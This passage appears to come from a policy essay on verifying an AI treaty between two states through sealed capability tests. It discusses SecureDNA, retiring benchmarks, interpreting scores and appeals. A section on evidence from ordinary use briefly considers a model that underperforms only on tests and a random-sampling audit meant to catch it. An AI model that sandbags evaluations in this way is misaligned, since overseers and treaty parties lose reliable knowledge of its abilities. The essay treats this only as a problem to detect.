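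### SecureDNA, a sealed list in daily use

Companies that make DNA to order can use SecureDNA to check whether an order contains a known hazard. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes SecureDNA, which is designed to keep both the customer's order and the list of hazards secret.

The company's software cuts the order into short pieces. For each piece x, it computes a hash M(x), raises it to a random power β to disguise it, and sends the result to several key servers. Each server holds a share of a secret key k, and in one example any three of five servers are enough. They apply their shares without reconstructing k. The company then removes β, leaving M(x)<sup>k</sup>. A database compares this value with known hazards stored in the same scrambled form. The key servers never receive the order itself, and the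 database never contains the order or the hazards in readable form.

The servers limit the number of queries, since anyone with unlimited queries could find the list by guessing. They also replace their shares regularly, so a thief has to steal enough shares between two replacements. After each check, the database returns a signed, dated record of how many pieces it screened and which version of the list it used.

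SecureDNA is encouraging for A and B because it suggests that people in rival countries can build and use a hazard list that most of them can't read. Its designers work in the United States, China, Denmark, Israel and Switzerland, and took no government money in order to stay neutral. They tested it on more than 67 million base pairs of DNA from American, European and Chinese suppliers. But the system assumes that the DNA maker wants to avoid making hazards, since a maker that doesn't can skip the check. A similar assumption may not hold for A, which has a strong interest in passing B's test.

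The method also relies on exact matches. An AI model has to read a task to answer it, so the task must be unencrypted inside some machine. Split keys can control when an enclave unlocks B's test, but they can't replace the enclave.

*Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025), an independent review, describes a weakness outside the core cryptography. The servers couldn't reliably verify who was contacting them, so a corrupt key server could impersonate an honest company and use that company's query allowance to probe the list. The reviewers rated the risk as low, partly because staff monitor queries, and the designers fixed the flaw in version 1.1.0 with about five lines of code.

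A more important problem for a treaty is that one foundation issues the root certificates and releases the software, however many servers share the key. A and B would have to divide control over updates and certificates too, or whoever wrote the next update could undo the split of the key. Sherman and colleagues also left the biology out of their review, so their findings have no bearing on whether the list names the right hazards.

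### Replacing a test before it stops working

SecureDNA's staff update their list daily. A and B can't renegotiate a test every day, but they do need to revise it sometimes. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) gives saturation, errors and outdated tasks as reasons to retire a test. A treaty test can also leak, or fall behind new ways of drawing out a model's abilities.

Sealing a benchmark's questions doesn't prevent saturation. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks and rated 29 as highly saturated, meaning that their scores no longer reliably separated the top five models. Benchmarks with hidden questions were no less saturated than public ones, but this is weak evidence because only four of the 60 were hidden. Older and smaller benchmarks tended to be more saturated.

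The count of 29 depends heavily on how the method treats the number of questions. To stop huge benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues treat a test of n questions as if it had only √n. Suppose the best model scores 90% on 400 questions and the fifth-best scores 85%. Their index, which runs from 0 to 1, would be about 0.79, or "high" saturation. If all 400 questions counted, it would be about 0.01. Counting every question moves 82% of the benchmarks to a different one of the five saturation bands, though their ranking changes little.

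An expiry date is the simplest remedy, since it forces a review even when one state would rather keep an obsolete test. But nobody knows the right lifetime. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) does not estimate a half-life for benchmarks and leaves open whether their useful lives are getting shorter. One year would be a guess, so either A or B should be able to demand an earlier review after a leak or a new elicitation method.

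A reserve of sealed tasks deals with leaks. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) proposes replacing a fixed share of questions every round and discarding questions after use. If A and B sealed 1,200 tasks, drew 100 a month at random and discarded them, the reserve would last a year. But all the tasks would date from the same time, so the last hundred would reflect what B's scientists feared when they wrote them. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes publishing all the questions after each sealed exam so that outsiders can audit the results. This works well for mathematics, but publishing questions about biological weapons could reveal dangerous information.

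Scheduled recalibration accounts for better elicitation, but the two states may disagree about what the new scores mean. Suppose a new prompting method raises an old reference model's score from 30 to 42. A might argue that the test has become easier and the trigger should rise by 12 points, while B might argue that the old model has become more dangerous. B is right if novices can use the method and get more real help from the model as a result, but A has a case if the method only makes the model better at taking the test. New trials with novices could settle this, so the treaty should keep the trigger at 60 until someone has run them.

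A and B need an interim rule in case the old test expires before they agree on a new one. Every such rule gives somebody a reason to stall. If training may continue without a test, the state closest to the trigger benefits from deadlock. A freeze on all training benefits the leader if it is content with its current lead. Keeping the old test but lowering its trigger by a point a month puts pressure on the leader and gives the follower a reason to wait. A compute cap on both states is cruder but needs no new test. The states could also let a neutral panel choose one of their two drafts, unchanged, for use for a year, which would give each state a reason to submit a draft the panel might accept. Whichever rule they choose, they have to agree on it before they know which of them would benefit from delay.

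### From a score to a finding about a state

Suppose A's newest model scores 58 on version 3 of the test. The enclave can attest that the model with this hash scored 58 on test version 3. It can't show whether A has crossed the threshold, because the state may own undeclared models and because the answer depends on what the score means.

The treaty banning all nuclear tests separates measurement from judgement. Under its text (CTBTO, 2023), an international data centre analyses signals and reports numerically how far each event meets agreed screening criteria. These reports are "without prejudice to final judgements" about what the event was, which states are responsible for making. A technical body for A and B could likewise report the score, the margin of error, the test version and the elicitation settings without using the word "violation".

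If the treaty stopped there, A and B could argue about every result, as governments did over the Threshold Test Ban. They can avoid much of this by agreeing in advance on a rule for interpreting scores. To allow for the 10-point margin of error, the rule could let training continue below 50 and halt it automatically at 70 or above. Scores in between, such as the 58, would be officially inconclusive and lead to further steps.

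A second test could help, but more testing alone seldom settles a close case. A and B would need about 2,300 tasks to shrink the margin of error around a score of 58 to two points. Retests are also open to abuse. If a model completes 62% of such tasks in the long run, it has about a 30% chance of scoring below 60 on any 100 of them. Over three separate attempts, it has about a two-in-three chance of scoring below 60 at least once. The treaty should therefore fix the number of retests and combine all the scores instead of letting A choose the score it prefers.

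Evidence from ordinary use might expose a model that underperforms only on tests. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) proposes that an auditor choose a random sample of future uses, publish a commitment to that choice before the uses happen, and reveal the choice afterwards. The system can't behave better on the sample, because only the auditor knows which uses are in it. If A's model failed simple biology questions in the enclave but answered similar ones for A's students, B would have good grounds for an investigation. But few ordinary users push a model to its limits, so a sample with nothing suspicious in it would be little evidence of the model's full ability.

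Some disagreements will remain. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a draft treaty with an article on disputes and ambiguous situations. The article is modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention and gives roles to a technical body and an Executive Council. The treaty mainly limits training compute, partly because researchers can't reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear. Its council would therefore have to decide how much computing a state had used, while A and B's council would also have to decide what a score of 58 means.

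Baker and colleagues set out escalating responses to ambiguous findings. Verifiers would start by asking for clarification, ideally through a permanent commission of experts. They could then investigate the suspicious area more closely, and later use more intrusive methods, such as compliance checks that reveal more than a yes or no. In extreme cases, they could demand that the state switch off some or all of its AI computing during the investigation. They could also impose partial penalties, so that a state couldn't escape punishment for a large violation by splitting it into many small, ambiguous ones.

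Most of these steps suit A and B, but the list deals with doubt about what a state did. Inspecting A's data centres more closely won't show whether B's tasks predict real help to a novice. For the score of 58, a closer investigation would mean the fuller assessment also used when the two states' tests disagree. A temporary pause is reasonable if the treaty limits its length. A partial penalty is harder to justify when nobody has broken a rule, and it would give A a reason to hide borderline models.

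### Who may open the test, and what it costs

The most useful evidence for an appeal is the transcript of the test. It contains both B's tasks and the answers of A's model, so neither state should hold it alone. The enclave could encrypt it and split the key in the same way as the key to the test. For sensitive data, Baker and colleagues suggest encrypted storage in a secured data centre for short periods, perhaps only days when checks find no discrepancy. They estimate that storing usage data adds around 0.01% or less to the cost of running the model, so the difficulty is leakage rather than cost. Days would be too short for a close result, so A and B might keep the transcript for a 60-day appeal period and then destroy the key shares.

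| Who examines the test | What they could settle | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Approved software in the enclave | Errors in counting or running the test | Very little |
| The expert panel | Wrong answers and unfair grading | A few more people know the tasks |
| The tested state's scientists | Doubts that need laboratory work | The opened tasks are useless for later tests |
| The public | Whether outsiders agree | Hazardous knowledge that nobody can take back |

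A and B should start at the top of this table and go further only if they have to. Even the panel's review needs rules about which marks it checks. Suppose A's model scores 62 out of 100 under a treaty that halts training at 60, and the grader was mistaken in 5% of the answers it marked right and 5% of those it marked wrong. Then about three of the 62 answers marked right are wrong, and about two of the 38 marked wrong are right. If the panel checks only the marks that A disputes, the score falls to 59 and A continues training. If it checks all 100, the score is 61 and A has to stop. An appeal by either side should therefore reopen every mark, or a random sample of both the answers marked right and those marked wrong.

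A might also appeal just to learn about the tasks. The treaty could limit how many tasks an appeal opens to A's scientists, and bar A from appealing again that year if the panel finds no fault. B would be tempted to call every task too dangerous to show, so opening the file should not require B's consent. B should also have to replace any task the panel finds faulty before using the test again.
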